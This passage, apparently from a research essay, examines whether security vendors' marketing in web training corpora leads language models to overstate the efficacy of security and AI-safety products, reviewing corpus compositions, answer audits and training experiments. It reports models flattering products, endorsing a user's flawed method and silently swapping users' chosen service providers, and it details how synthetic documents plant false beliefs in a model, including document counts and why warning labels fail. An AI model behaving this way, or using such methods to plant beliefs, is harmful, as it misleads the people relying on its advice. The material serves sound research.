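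There are also good reasons to expect a small effect. Company pages make up 34% of the seed's tokens but only 11% of its documents. If each document counted as one example, the classifier mostly saw vulnerability records, which make up 83% of the documents. The cut-off was lenient too. Pages scoring above 0.9 supplied only 1.2 billion of the 15.3 billion tokens, so most of the selected text did not closely resemble the seed. Yu and colleagues did not measure how much of the selected text came from vendors, so the size of any effect is unknown.

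In *RedSage*, Suryanto, Naseer and colleagues (2026), from Khalifa University in Abu Dhabi and two European universities, trained a classifier on Reddit and Stack Exchange posts and research papers, using forum categories, tags and keywords as labels. This classifier has less reason to favour a vendor's style, but it would still accept vendor pages because they are on topic. It selected 89.8 billion tokens of FineWeb, nearly six times as many as Trend Micro's classifier selected before deduplication. The two teams may have used different releases of FineWeb, but a gap that large suggests that the amount of text counted as cybersecurity depends heavily on how each team defines it.

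Vendor pages also entered RedSage's training data through a second source. The team added about 700 million tokens from what it calls trusted cybersecurity sources to its filtered web text, and 68.2 million of these are the company websites and one small reference collection from Primus-Seed. Trend Micro had listed the company pages under "Cybersecurity Companies Websites", but RedSage's list labels them "Primus Seed (Website, Mitre)", so a reader would have to look up the older paper to learn that most of this text came from vendors.

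Cisco, which also sells security products, built its corpus from its own web crawl. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* (Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues, 2025) describes starting from a range of security sites, following links, and keeping the pages that a classifier judged relevant to cybersecurity, which produced 5.1 billion tokens. Cisco filtered pages for relevance and text quality, not for who wrote them, and the report gives no breakdown by source, so the vendor share is unknown.

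Cisco's team did not use FineWeb because its language filter, which is meant to keep English pages, rejects many vulnerability records. The records are full of version numbers, codes and broken sentences, while a brochure in fluent English would pass. A general corpus could therefore lose the record of a flaw in a security product but keep the marketing for it.

*Ignore Me But Don't Replace Me* (Jang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) has the most useful list of sources, though the project is smaller and older. The team collected about 150,000 online articles to train a security model called CyBERTuned, and published the name, type and page count of nearly 60 sites. By these counts, about 40% of the pages come from corporate blogs, 47% from news sites and 14% from personal blogs.

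| Corpus | Builder | Size | Text listed as coming from companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primus-Seed | Trend Micro | 190.9 million tokens | 65.8 million tokens (34%) |
| Primus-FineWeb | Trend Micro | 2.57 billion tokens | Not counted |
| RedSage | Khalifa University and others | About 12.6 billion tokens | About 66 million tokens (0.5%), all from Primus-Seed |
| Foundation-Sec | Cisco | 5.1 billion tokens | Not counted |
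| CyBERTuned articles | S2W and others | About 150,000 articles | About 40% of pages |

RedSage's 0.5% counts only vendor pages that were already labelled. The 11.7 billion tokens of filtered web text that make up most of the corpus are unlabelled, so the 0.5% is not comparable with the 34% and 40%.

Much of what security companies publish is sound and hard to find elsewhere. They investigate break-ins, analyze malicious software and publish their findings, partly to show customers how good they are. Jang and colleagues chose 30 sites from their collection to make a more technically detailed subset, and 20 of them were corporate blogs. The corporate share of pages rose from about 40% in the full collection to about half in the subset. A developer who removed every vendor's site would lose some of the best threat research along with the marketing.

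It is less clear how much such text helps a model. When Kassianik and colleagues compared security models, one trained on Primus-Seed scored 66.0% on a multiple-choice test of threat intelligence, compared with 62.3% for its base model. On the other three security tests, the difference was less than one percentage point in either direction. These tests cover attack methods, standards and types of weakness, so a model could do well on all of them and still wrongly say that every guardrail catches 99% of attacks.

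### Why it is hard to tell who wrote a page

Counting vendor text by web address requires knowing who owns each site, and most addresses are unfamiliar. In their 200-billion-token corpus, Wettig and colleagues found 18,500 domains with more than 1,000 pages each and 14.7 million with fewer. A determined team could look up the owners of the first group but not the second, which would include most small vendors.

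Looking up a site's owner doesn't always help. The list by Jang and colleagues files Security Intelligence under news, although IBM, which sells security products and services, published it. Their corporate category includes CERT/CC, a university-based centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, and the Honeynet Project, a non-profit research group. These are small errors in a list that people compiled by hand for a different purpose, but they would make a count of vendor sites miss some and wrongly include others. A list of millions of sites would have many more such errors.

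Counting by web address cannot identify sponsored articles, because the seller pays for the text but the publisher owns the address. A count by address or format would also have classified the ransomware paper with the 80% figure as academic writing, although half of its authors worked for a security company. FineWeb-Edu more than triples the share of academic writing.

Ghostwriting is even harder to detect. If an agency writes an article and a consultant publishes it on a personal blog, the web address and the text may not show that a vendor was involved. Developers can also obscure where text came from by rewriting it. Yu and colleagues used language models to turn some crawled pages that they found hard to read into blog posts, textbook passages or questions and answers. They don't specify which pages, but if any were product pages, the new versions may repeat the vendor's claims in the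 style of a textbook.

Press releases raise a different difficulty, because news services copy them across many sites. Developers remove copies with a method called MinHash. The version that Trend Micro borrowed from FineWeb breaks each document into overlapping runs of five words and computes 112 numerical fingerprints from them, in 14 groups of eight. Two documents count as duplicates if all eight fingerprints match in at least one group. Let s be their similarity, meaning the number of runs they share divided by the number of different runs in the two together. Each fingerprint matches with probability s, so

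probability of detecting the copy = 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

The probability that deduplication catches a copy is over 99.9% for a press release with a few changed words (s = 0.9) and 77% at s = 0.75. For a retelling of the same length that shares half of its runs with the original, s is one-third and the probability is only about 0.2%. Because deduplication misses such rewrites, AWS's 99% claim would remain in the data in each site's own wording, and a model would be trained on it as several separate documents.

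Common Crawl periodically publishes a new snapshot of the web, and FineWeb removes duplicates only within each snapshot. A page that stays online for years can therefore appear many times in FineWeb, and developers who use the dataset as published keep these copies. When Yu and colleagues at Trend Micro removed duplicates across all snapshots, the number of security documents fell from 20.3 million to 3.4 million, about a sixth of the original number. Product pages and old press releases may be among the most repeated because they often stay online unchanged, but Yu and colleagues did not report which kinds of text had the most copies.

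### Publishers that block AI crawlers

Many publishers, especially news organisations, now ask AI companies' crawlers not to collect their pages. Vendors want their products to be found, so they have a reason to let crawlers in. If crawlers honour these requests, commercial text could make up a larger share of newer corpora even if vendors publish no more than before.

Even if the press blocked crawlers completely, the promotional share of web text as a whole would rise only moderately. News articles make up 9.0% of the WebOrganizer corpus. Removing all of them would raise the share of the four promotional formats from 18.8% to 20.7%. Removing all the long-form journalism, essays and other professional non-fiction as well would raise it to 22.3%.

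Security is more exposed to promotional text because few sources publish independent writing about it. Eight news sites supply 47% of the pages collected for CyBERTuned. Without them, the share from corporate blogs would rise from about 40% to about 75%, and personal blogs would supply the rest.

Both calculations describe an extreme case. Some publishers don't block crawlers, some sell their archives to AI companies, and copies from earlier crawls stay in circulation. A real estimate would require applying the same classifier to crawls from before and after the blocks.

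### From a share of the corpus to a model's answer

Promotional text could make up a large share of training data without influencing a model's answers, because a model may learn to distinguish brochures from test reports. The training experiments described later address whether this happens.

The share of pages about a product that derive from its vendor may be a more useful measure than the promotional share of the whole corpus. Suppose a new guardrail appears on 40 pages in a corpus. Its maker wrote 30 of them, eight retell its announcements, and two report independent tests. Then 95% of the pages about that guardrail derive from the vendor, whether promotional text makes up 15% of the corpus or 5%. An established antivirus product with years of published tests could have a far lower figure in the same corpus. Researchers can measure this in any open corpus by searching for the product's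 name and reading the results. A new product should have few enough pages to check who wrote each one by hand.

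## What models say when asked about security products

Researchers can test whether models repeat what vendors write by asking them about products and grading the answers. Prakash, Lee and colleagues (2024) did this for consumer security in *Assessment of LLM Responses to End-user Security Questions*. Some of the answers promised too much, and they suspected marketing was the cause, though they weren't trying to measure commercial slant.

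### A study of 900 answers

The team collected 858 questions, many of them from the FAQ pages of security organisations and companies. They wrote others from templates, such as "Why should I trust [password manager] with my passwords?" They added 42 rewordings and asked GPT-4 all 900 questions. Half were about passwords and other ways of logging in, and 163 were about antivirus software.

Five researchers with a background in computer security graded the answers for accuracy, thoroughness, relevance and directness. An answer was direct if it began by answering the question. The graders compared each answer with a source they considered authoritative and drew on their own expertise. Before dividing up the work, four of them independently graded the same 72 answers. Their agreement on accuracy was 0.73, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which is substantial for judgments of this kind.

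GPT-4 met all four standards in 415 of the 900 answers, or 46%. It gave fully accurate, thorough and relevant answers to 44% of the 398 questions that mentioned a product, platform or company, compared with 60% of the others.

Changes to software menus could account for much of that gap, so it is not evidence of commercial slant. The most common error in the study was wrong instructions for using software, such as directing Safari users to a "Preferences" option that the browser no longer had. People who ask how to do something in a product usually name the product.

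The researchers then checked whether Google's Gemini and Meta's LLaMA made the same kinds of mistake. They had identified 13 error patterns in 304 of GPT-4's answers, so they gave those 304 questions to the other two models and read the answers until each pattern appeared. After 172 answers from each model, they had found all 13 patterns in both. The check doesn't measure how often Gemini and LLaMA make these errors, because the researchers used only questions that GPT-4 had answered badly and stopped reading once they had found an example of each pattern.

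The pattern closest to commercial slant is what the paper calls over-prescription. In 19 answers, the three models recommended a security technology for something the technology can't do, or left out its limits. GPT-4 and Gemini recommended virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt a device's internet traffic, as protection against phishing. A phishing message tricks people into giving away passwords or money, and encryption doesn't stop anyone from typing a password into a fake website. GPT-4 and LLaMA recommended firewalls against phishing, although a firewall only controls which network connections a computer accepts. All three models said that VPNs could prevent identity theft.

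Nineteen is a small number. Even if all of these answers had come from GPT-4, they would make up only 2% of its 900.

GPT-4 and LLaMA also didn't mention any of the past security incidents at the password manager LastPass or the login service Okta, though Prakash and colleagues say both companies have a history of handling such incidents badly or playing them down. Gemini brought up breaches when a question was about LastPass, but it didn't advise users to consider a company's past incidents when choosing a password manager. GPT-4 included LastPass in its suggestions when the researchers asked whether they could get a free password manager. Some answers read like marketing, including one that said the password manager Dashlane had "earned the trust of millions of users worldwide".

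### Marketing and other explanations

Prakash and colleagues proposed that the models had learned unverified claims from marketing and blog posts. They call this speculation because the developers had not released their training data, so the team could not check. The brochure-like sentences fit the idea well, but most of the other evidence has at least one competing explanation.

Official advice may recommend the same products. The team drew its questions from government agencies, banks and universities as well as vendors, but doesn't report how often the official guides recommend firewalls or VPNs. A general list of safety tips might include a firewall for good reasons. A model trained on many such lists could then recommend a firewall when asked about phishing, where it doesn't help, even if the model had learned nothing from vendors.

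Training that makes a chatbot sound helpful could have the same effect. After pretraining, developers usually train a chatbot further on people's ratings of its answers, and raters may prefer answers that look thorough and encouraging. A reader who doesn't know what a firewall does may prefer a longer list of anti-phishing measures that includes one. Some of the questions also invited praise. A user who asks "Why should I trust" a given password manager is requesting reasons in its favour, so an answer that leaves out its breaches is incomplete but not surprising.

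Old training data explains some errors better than marketing does. In 65 answers, the models gave outdated password advice, such as using complex mixtures of characters and changing passwords regularly. The latest guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, recommends neither. Prakash and colleagues blamed marketing for this advice too, but following it doesn't require buying anything. Old data might also explain why GPT-4 still suggested LastPass after its security incident in 2022. It can't easily explain why earlier incidents went unmentioned, because one of the LastPass notices the paper cites dates from 2015.

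Models also make mistakes that could hurt sellers. Gemini said that AVG's security app for iPhones did not exist, and that Hack Alerts, a feature of AVG's antivirus software, might be a scam. Other mistakes favoured sellers, such as answers that credited antivirus products with call blocking and anti-theft features that the makers' own websites don't mention. If models had a commercial slant, they would make more flattering errors than damaging ones. Prakash and colleagues did not sort the errors this way, so their results can't show whether the models favour sellers or are just unreliable.

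Their method could also have hidden some slant. They counted security vendors among their trusted sources, and they often graded an answer against the same website that had supplied the question. If AVG's help page overstated what its software does and GPT-4 repeated it, a grader could have marked the answer as accurate. The graders' own expertise would catch an obvious mistake, such as the claim that a firewall stops phishing, but few experts could tell from memory whether a product detects 99% of viruses or 90%. More than 19 answers may therefore have been overstated, though marketing may have caused fewer than 19.

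### Audits of newer models

The models in that study are now several generations old. In *HelpBench*, Meiklejohn, Consolvo and colleagues (2026) tested 18 newer ones, including GPT 5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6. They reworded 450 requests for help from Reddit, 50 on each of nine topics, and specialists wrote a marking scheme for each request. Each model answered every request five times, giving 40,500 answers. A language model marked the answers, and its scores correlated at 0.85 with the specialists'.

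The models averaged 82%. They scored 81% on security tools, such as antivirus software and firewalls, and 79% on privacy tools, such as VPNs, so questions about tools were only slightly harder than the rest. But 14% of all answers scored below 65%. Newer versions were not reliably better, and scores within a model family mostly changed by three percentage points or less from one version to the next.

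Every marking scheme in HelpBench deducts points from an answer that "overstates the effectiveness or ineffectiveness of certain approaches". This is close to what an audit of efficacy claims would need to measure, but Meiklejohn and colleagues report the item only in a pool with others, such as giving too much information or sounding unprofessional. The item also treats underselling a product the same as overselling it. The marking instructions restrict it to explicit and precise claims, such as a success rate of 85%, so an answer would not lose points on this item for a vague assurance that a VPN keeps people safe from phishing. Separate results for overselling and underselling would show whether current models tend to oversell.

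In one of the lowest-scoring questions, a user described destroying sensitive files by moving them into an encrypted vault and then shredding the vault. This method is flawed because moving a file can leave a recoverable copy outside the vault. The models averaged 53% on the question, and one sample answer called the method thorough. That answer endorsed the user's own idea rather than a company's claim, which fits a habit of agreeing with people better than it fits the influence of marketing.

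In *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026) took 270 requests for advice from a public collection of real chatbot conversations and put each one to five models ten times. Three language models then scored the answers from 1 to 10 against checklists. GPT 5.5 averaged at least 7, which counts as good, on 98% of the questions. Llama 4, which anyone can download, did so on 47%.

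These scores might miss an overstated product claim. GPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 each gave its own answers the highest marks, so Kim and colleagues averaged the scores of all three judges, but that doesn't help if the judges share a mistaken belief. Two language models also drafted the checklists. Two researchers reviewed every checklist, but a claim that both models accepted might still not have been listed as an error.

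Asking a question repeatedly helps show whether a model has a stable belief, but not whether the belief is correct. When Kim and colleagues asked whether HTTPS, which encrypts web connections, makes a site safe, Claude 4.7 contradicted itself. It said in one run that HTTPS guarantees both encryption and a check of the site's domain, and in another that it guarantees only encryption. Both answers scored at least 9. The commercial models could search the web, so some of these differences may come from the pages they found. Llama 4 was the most consistent of the five models, with compatible answers to 97% of the questions, but it was also the least accurate.

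None of these audits tested what models say about how well guardrails, AI-text detectors or deepfake detectors work, so they don't show whether models overstate the effectiveness of AI safety tools. Their results on consumer security are a weak guide, because there is probably much less independent writing about a new guardrail than about passwords or VPNs.

### Leanings towards providers and towards AI

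Researchers have measured commercial leanings more directly in other fields. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Hand*, studied which companies' services models choose when they write code. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to write programs for 30 purposes, such as speech recognition or cloud hosting, without naming a provider. They then measured how concentrated the choices were with the Gini index:

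G = Σ (2i − n − 1) · xᵢ / (n · Σ xᵢ)

Here n is the number of providers and xᵢ is how often the model used provider i, with the providers numbered from least to most used. G is 0 if the model uses all of them equally. If there are five providers and the model always uses the same one, G is 0.8. The median G in the study was 0.80.

Concentration varied with the program's purpose. Nearly 79% of the speech recognition programs used Google's services. Authentication and identity management, the purpose closest to security products, was among the least concentrated, with an average of 0.66.

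A high Gini index doesn't by itself show slant, because a model may have good reasons to keep choosing the same service. Market share offers a rough comparison. Amazon had 32% of the cloud market and appeared in over 30% of the cloud-hosting programs, while Microsoft's Azure had 23% of the market but appeared in only 2% of the programs.

Zhang and colleagues could not identify the source of the mismatch because they had no access to the training data. Companies differ in how much sample code they publish, and a model trained on it would favour those that publish the most. In that case, vendors' technical documentation would have influenced the model, rather than their marketing. The request was for "open-source services", and that wording may also have mattered.

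The models sometimes replaced a provider that the user had already chosen. When Zhang and colleagues gave them existing code to debug, translate or extend, the models did this in 2% of about 571,000 answers. In a separate test with human participants, 87% did not notice such a replacement. A programmer may end up with a different provider without having asked for a recommendation, whereas a buyer who asks for advice can see which product the model recommends.

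*Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) tested 11 models for a general lean towards AI, which is relevant here because many AI safety tools are themselves AI products. The models had no access to the web, so their answers reflect only training. When asked for the top five options in areas such as careers, studies and investments, they included AI in 75% of their lists, usually in first place. This could be sound advice. The questions also asked for the best options "right now" or used similar wording, which makes models recommend AI more often.

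They therefore turned to questions with answers they could check. Using US government records, they asked the models to estimate salaries for AI jobs and for closely matched jobs outside AI. The models overestimated the AI salaries by 11.0% on average and the others by 3.5%. In 495 matched pairs, they also swapped the two job titles and kept every other detail the same. An AI title raised the predicted salary by 10.2%, although the AI jobs in these pairs paid only 2.7% more. The models therefore overstated the ratio of AI to non-AI pay by about 7% (1.102 / 1.027 = 1.073).

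In a narrower comparison, the models showed the same lean, overestimating the number of degrees and other credentials awarded by AI programmes about 28% more than they did for other computing programmes.

Of these results, the salary estimates are the most similar to an overstated detection rate, because they compare a model's number with a recorded one. They also suggest that a model can be too optimistic about a whole category without repeating any one seller's claim. Such a model might overrate every AI-based detector, even one whose maker had never advertised it. Trabelsi and colleagues mention several possible causes of this optimism, including public enthusiasm for AI and training that rewards ambitious or agreeable answers, but they did not test any of them.

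### What changing a name can show

In *A Systematic Investigation of Bias in Large Language Models for Advertising Relevance*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft tested whether GPT-4o judges the same advertisement differently when it carries a different company's name. They asked the model to rate the match between an advertisement and a search query as good, fair or bad. They used 2,000 retail and 878 job advertisements from real logs, all paired with queries that named no company. They replaced the advertiser's name throughout each advertisement, including its web address, and repeated every test ten times.

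| Name in the advertisement | Rated bad | Rated bad or fair |
|---|---|---|
| Original retailer | 11.7% | 51.0% |
| Retailer A (large and well known) | 14.6% | 59.4% |
| Five other retailers | 15.1% to 16.6% | 58.6% to 62.4% |
| Original job advertiser | 9.9% | 56.3% |
| Job Platform A (the better known) | 14.4% | 59.6% |
| Job Platform B | 15.3% | 64.5% |

Microsoft shifted the published figures by undisclosed amounts to protect business information. The differences between retailers, and between job advertisers, are still accurate, but the individual figures are not.

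The well-known names had a small and uneven advantage. GPT-4o rated Retailer A's advertisements bad less often than those of the five other substitutes, but one of the five had a slightly lower combined share of bad and fair ratings. The two job platforms differed more clearly, by about five percentage points in that combined share.

The original advertisers did better than every substitute. A likely reason is that their names fit the advertisements. An advertisement for hats makes more sense from a hat shop than from a chain that may not sell any. If so, changing the name affects how plausible the advertisement is as well as how famous the advertiser is, and a large general retailer might do well just because readers would believe it sells almost anything.

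Because only the name changes, a consistent difference between two versions must come from the name. But that difference can reflect anything the model has learned about the company. The test would give the same result whether a model favoured Retailer A because its training data contained a lot of the company's marketing, because customers and journalists had praised the company, or because the company appeared in more examples of good matches.

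A test of guardrails would have the same limit. Suppose a researcher writes one description of a guardrail, puts AWS's name on one copy and a little-known start-up's name on another, and asks a model what share of attacks each product would catch. A consistently higher figure for AWS would show that the name affects the model's estimate, but not that AWS's marketing caused the effect. The difference might not be a mistake, because the name would be useful information if AWS's product did catch more attacks. Trabelsi and colleagues addressed this problem by comparing the effect of a job title with the real difference in pay. A similar comparison for guardrails would require independently tested detection rates for both products.

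Wang and colleagues came closer to finding a source by changing a model's training data. They first trained a smaller model, Qwen-7B, on 700,000 examples of queries and advertisements that already had relevance labels. On average, the chance of relevance it predicted was 1.5 percentage points higher for Retailer A than for the other five retailers. When they randomly removed half of Retailer A's advertisements from the training data and retrained the model, the gap was still 1.4 points. When they instead removed half of Retailer A's advertisements labeled good or fair, the gap disappeared.

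This suggests that the model favoured Retailer A because its labels were favourable, not because it appeared often. The result is tentative because the original lead was small and the paper reports only one retrained model for each change. The labels were also judgments about whether an advertisement matched a query, not sellers' claims about how well a product works.

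## Experiments that change the training text and measure the answers

The most detailed study of whether slanted web text causes slanted answers is about a government. A government that scripts news articles is like a vendor that commissions them, because both care what readers conclude and their wording reappears on sites they don't own.

### From Chinese state media to a model's answers

In *State media control influences large language models*, published in Nature, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced Chinese government text from web corpora to chatbot answers. They started with 530,694 newspaper articles based on government scripts and 198,872 articles from an app that teaches the political thought of Xi Jinping. They searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open corpus derived from Common Crawl, for pages that shared many five-word sequences with these articles.

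About 3.1 million pages, or 1.64%, matched. Among pages that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was between 3% and 24%, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching pages came from a known government or news site, so removing those sites would have left most of the copied text.

The makers of commercial models keep their training text secret, so the team tested the models for memorisation. They picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state media and gave models from OpenAI and Anthropic the first half of each. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of them nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from other Chinese web pages. This suggests that the models had seen the phrases in training, but not that the phrases changed their answers. The same test would work on a vendor's slogans.

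To test for an effect on answers, Waight and colleagues gave extra pretraining to three copies of Llama 2 13B, a small open model trained on very little Chinese. They trained one copy on scripted news, one on general Chinese web pages, and one on unscripted news in state-controlled media, matched to the scripted articles by topic, year and length. They then gave all three the same English training in how to answer questions. They used GPT-4o to compare the three copies' answers to 144 questions about China with those of a model without the extra pretraining.

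After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave an answer more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. All three kinds of text raised the figure, but scripted news raised it most. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model said yes, but the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that "China is a democratic country".

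The comparison with matched news makes this result convincing because it shows that not all Chinese news about politics shifts the answers as much. A test of vendor text needs a similar comparison, since any text about guardrails might lead a model to describe them more confidently.

The experiment probably exaggerates the effect in a commercial model. Text used late in training tends to influence a model more, and here the scripted articles came last and were not mixed with other text. In CulturaX, only about one page in 60 matches them. The 80% figure measures how often an answer was more favourable, not by how much.

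The team therefore looked for the same pattern in commercial models by asking questions in two languages. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to Chinese questions with its answers to the English versions, all translated into a single language. They judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. When the questions weren't about China, they chose the answer to the Chinese version 52.8% of the time, close to chance. In a test of 37 countries, models were more favourable to a government in its country's language if the country's press was less free.

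These comparisons are correlations, and people who write in Chinese may praise their government for reasons other than scripted news. The models are also old, but Waight and colleagues replicated the memorisation, language and country results on the newest models at publication. An auditor could not easily study vendors by comparing languages, because guardrail marketing and the tests that contradict it are both mostly in English.

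*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) found a related correlation in English text. The researchers classified samples of the training data behind three open model families, then compared the data's stances on eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare, with the models' stances. The correlation was 0.88, and it was already present in most models before their developers trained them to chat. The study covered only eight issues and the researchers didn't change the data, so this is weaker evidence of a cause than the Llama experiment.

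### State media in other languages

Chinese state media is a small part of the state media in web text. In October, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) released WorldStateMedia, a dataset of 118 million articles in 114 languages, with *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*. They found the articles by searching FineWeb and its multilingual version for the web addresses of state media outlets. They count independent public broadcasters such as the BBC as state media, along with outlets under government control.

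| Language | State media's share of all pages | Share of those pages from government-controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian (Nynorsk) | 7.7% | 0.0% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% |

The share is 0.2% to 0.6% in English crawls and 0.2% in Chinese. The Chinese figure is much lower than the 1.64% in CulturaX because Li and colleagues counted pages by web address, while Waight and colleagues looked for copied text. Only 12% of the matching pages came from government or news sites, and counting just those would reduce 1.64% to 0.2%. The agreement is partly luck, since the corpora and lists of outlets differ. But counting vendor text by web address could miss most of it in the same way.

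WorldStateMedia also shows that, among state media pages in English crawls, the share from government-controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Much of the rise came after late 2024, when the number of pages from independent outlets fell several-fold. Li and colleagues attribute this drop to publishers opting out of AI crawling. They applied each outlet's 2025 classification to every year, but using the 2022 classifications also gives a large rise, from 33% to 82%.

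Over the same period, state media as a whole fell from 0.36% to 0.19% of English pages. Controlled outlets therefore grew only from about 0.14% to 0.18% of the corpus, although they came to dominate their subject. Vendors could come to dominate text about guardrails in the same way if the security press blocks crawlers and vendors don't.

Li and colleagues also tested retrieval. They asked four models from 2024 which country various disputed territories belong to, using 720 questions in the languages of the countries that claim them. Adding state media articles to the models' input lowered agreement with the reference answers in 8 of 16 set-ups, raised it in two and made no difference in six. Adding Wikipedia articles raised agreement in seven of eight set-ups. However, the reference answers also came from Wikipedia, which gave its articles an advantage.

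Pooling articles from all the rival countries made the answers more consistent across languages, but these answers agreed least with the reference. A buyer whose search returns pages from several competing vendors might likewise get a stable answer that is wrong. The comparison is loose because competing guardrails can both work, while only one country can own a given territory.

### How much text it takes to plant a belief

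The experiments on state media measure a general lean, while others test whether training can make a model believe one specific false claim. In synthetic document fine-tuning, researchers have a language model write thousands of documents that treat the claim as true, then train another model on them. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) used a version of this method, which Anthropic researchers had published earlier that year.

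Researchers planted 24 false claims, usually one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. One was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). For each claim, they generated 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers, and mixed them with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

The team then checked whether the model used the claim or only repeated it. They asked it to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. They also told it that it had just learned something false, and had another model argue with it for four turns. The planted beliefs mostly persisted, except for claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as a false law of gravity. In a separate test on a reasoning model, extra thinking made little difference.

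Putting a false claim in the model's instructions, instead of training the model on it, had a weaker effect. The model used the claim in its answers but often abandoned it when challenged. Vendor claims that a model finds while searching may be easier to correct than those it learned in training, although a retrieved web page is not the same as an instruction.

Several features of the documents affected how well the method worked:

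- **Number:** Belief typically appeared somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. For plausible claims, repeating a smaller set of documents worked about as well as writing new ones. The repeated copies of old vendor pages in FineWeb could therefore matter.
- **Variety:** More varied documents hardly changed the answers to direct questions, but they made the model much more likely to apply the claim elsewhere. By analogy, one press release copied across many sites might teach a model to recite "99%", while a mixture of white papers, reviews and case studies might also lead it to plan a bank's defences around that figure.
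- **Consistency:** Documents worked better when they agreed with each other and stated the claim directly. Making them more realistic mattered much less. Replacing the people and institutions in them with famous ones, or removing them, made no clear difference.
- **Plausibility:** The more probable the original model considered a false claim, the more easily training planted it. This explained about 60% of the variation in success on most measures.

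Efficacy claims are usually plausible. Nothing in a model's basic knowledge rules out a guardrail that catches 99% of attacks, and if nobody has tested the product, no other document contradicts the figure. In the experiments, models often accepted claims about events that happened after their training data ended, even before the researchers trained them on any further documents.

Warnings in the training documents did little to stop models from adopting false beliefs. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. A longer version listed the false statements. Both notices weakened belief in the most implausible claims but had little or no effect on the others, although the model could recognise the documents as untrustworthy when asked. Planting false beliefs failed completely only when the team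 trained the model on chats in which it was instructed to pretend that the claim was true. A small-print disclosure that a company paid for an article is a much weaker warning, so it would probably do little by itself.

### Limits of planted beliefs

Half of the documents in these experiments asserted the claim, whereas vendor pages in pretraining are scattered among trillions of tokens of other text. The researchers also trained chatbots that were already finished, and this extra training can have side effects.

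Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, found that this kind of training can make a chatbot treat unrelated fictional things as real. They trained versions of Qwen3-14B on documents about hidden behaviours, such as self-promotion. The unmodified model gave the Tyrell Corporation, a company from the film Blade Runner, a 3% chance of being real, compared with 53% after training. The figure was only 18% when the team instead trained the model's earlier, pre-chat version and transferred the resulting changes to the chatbot.

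An experiment that trains a model on guardrail brochures could run into the same problem. If the training made the model more credulous about companies in general, the model might overrate every security product for reasons unrelated to marketing. Nutter and colleagues found that starting each training document with a special tag largely removed the effect. Slocum's team used such a tag, so the problem may be smaller in their results.

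It is also unclear how far a planted belief affects later behaviour. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes training Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a test to score well) as compatible with good behaviour. The documents contained about 200 million tokens, ten times as many as Slocum's team used for each claim. The training was meant to stop a model that learns to reward hack from becoming misaligned in other ways, but it did not work.

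Documents may influence a model more if it is trained on them earlier. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended values before teaching them how to behave as assistants. Two models given identical later training could still adopt different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on. Vendor pages in a web corpus also come before assistant training, so this experiment is closer to how they enter a model's training.

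### Optimism about a brand or a whole category

Waight and colleagues argue that companies could influence models in the same way as governments. They expect influence to be strongest when an institution publishes a lot, uses consistent wording, and writes in a language that few others use and that makes up little of the training data.

A guardrail start-up can easily keep its wording consistent. It may also have something like a language of its own, if nearly every page that names its product derives from its own announcements. But it probably doesn't publish enough to change a model's answers. The hypothetical new guardrail appeared on 40 pages, far fewer than the 2,000 to 10,000 documents used to plant most false claims. Even six copies of each page in the corpus would make only 240. This comparison is rough, because the threshold comes from a different kind of training and a claim that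 nothing contradicts may need fewer documents.

Guardrail makers may well publish enough text between them to affect a model's answers. They disagree about whose product is best, as when Gate's makers objected to the published figure for Lakera Guard, but they all want buyers to believe that guardrails work and that every company with a chatbot needs one. If models learn what many documents repeat, they should absorb this shared message more than the competing claims, which should partly cancel out. Vendor text is therefore more likely to make a model too optimistic about guardrails in general than about one brand, though none of these experiments tested this inference.

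The argument is stronger for rankings than for detection rates. Only one product can be the best, but any number of products can advertise a 99% detection rate, so a model could learn every vendor's figure without contradiction. A company as large as AWS might also generate enough text, including retellings by others, to affect what a model says about its brand.

Optimism about the category could be weak too, because vendors can't silence critics as a state can. Independent testers publish poor results, and companies selling a newer kind of product have a reason to criticise the older kind. The optimism also might not spread far. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports that training models on liberal or conservative conversations shifted their answers less as questions moved away from the original subject. Marketing for guardrails might similarly have less effect on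 what a model says about deepfake detectors.

The mistaken advice to use VPNs against phishing and the inflated estimates of AI salaries, both from the earlier audits, fit the idea of optimism about a category. Neither study established that marketing caused them.

### A direct test with vendor pages

None of the experiments described here added or removed marketing text about security or AI safety products. Researchers could test the effect of such text directly with OLMo 3, a model whose developers have published its training data and intermediate versions. After the main stage of pretraining, OLMo 3 has a shorter stage that uses a higher-quality mixture of about 100 billion tokens. Researchers could add or remove marketing text in this mixture and leave everything else unchanged.

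They would first search it for pages about guardrails, AI-text detectors and similar products, and check by hand who wrote and paid for each one. If the mixture held too few vendor pages, they could add some from the larger corpus. They would then train three versions of the model from the same starting point:

| Version | Text in the places where vendor pages would appear | What the comparison shows |
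|---|---|---|
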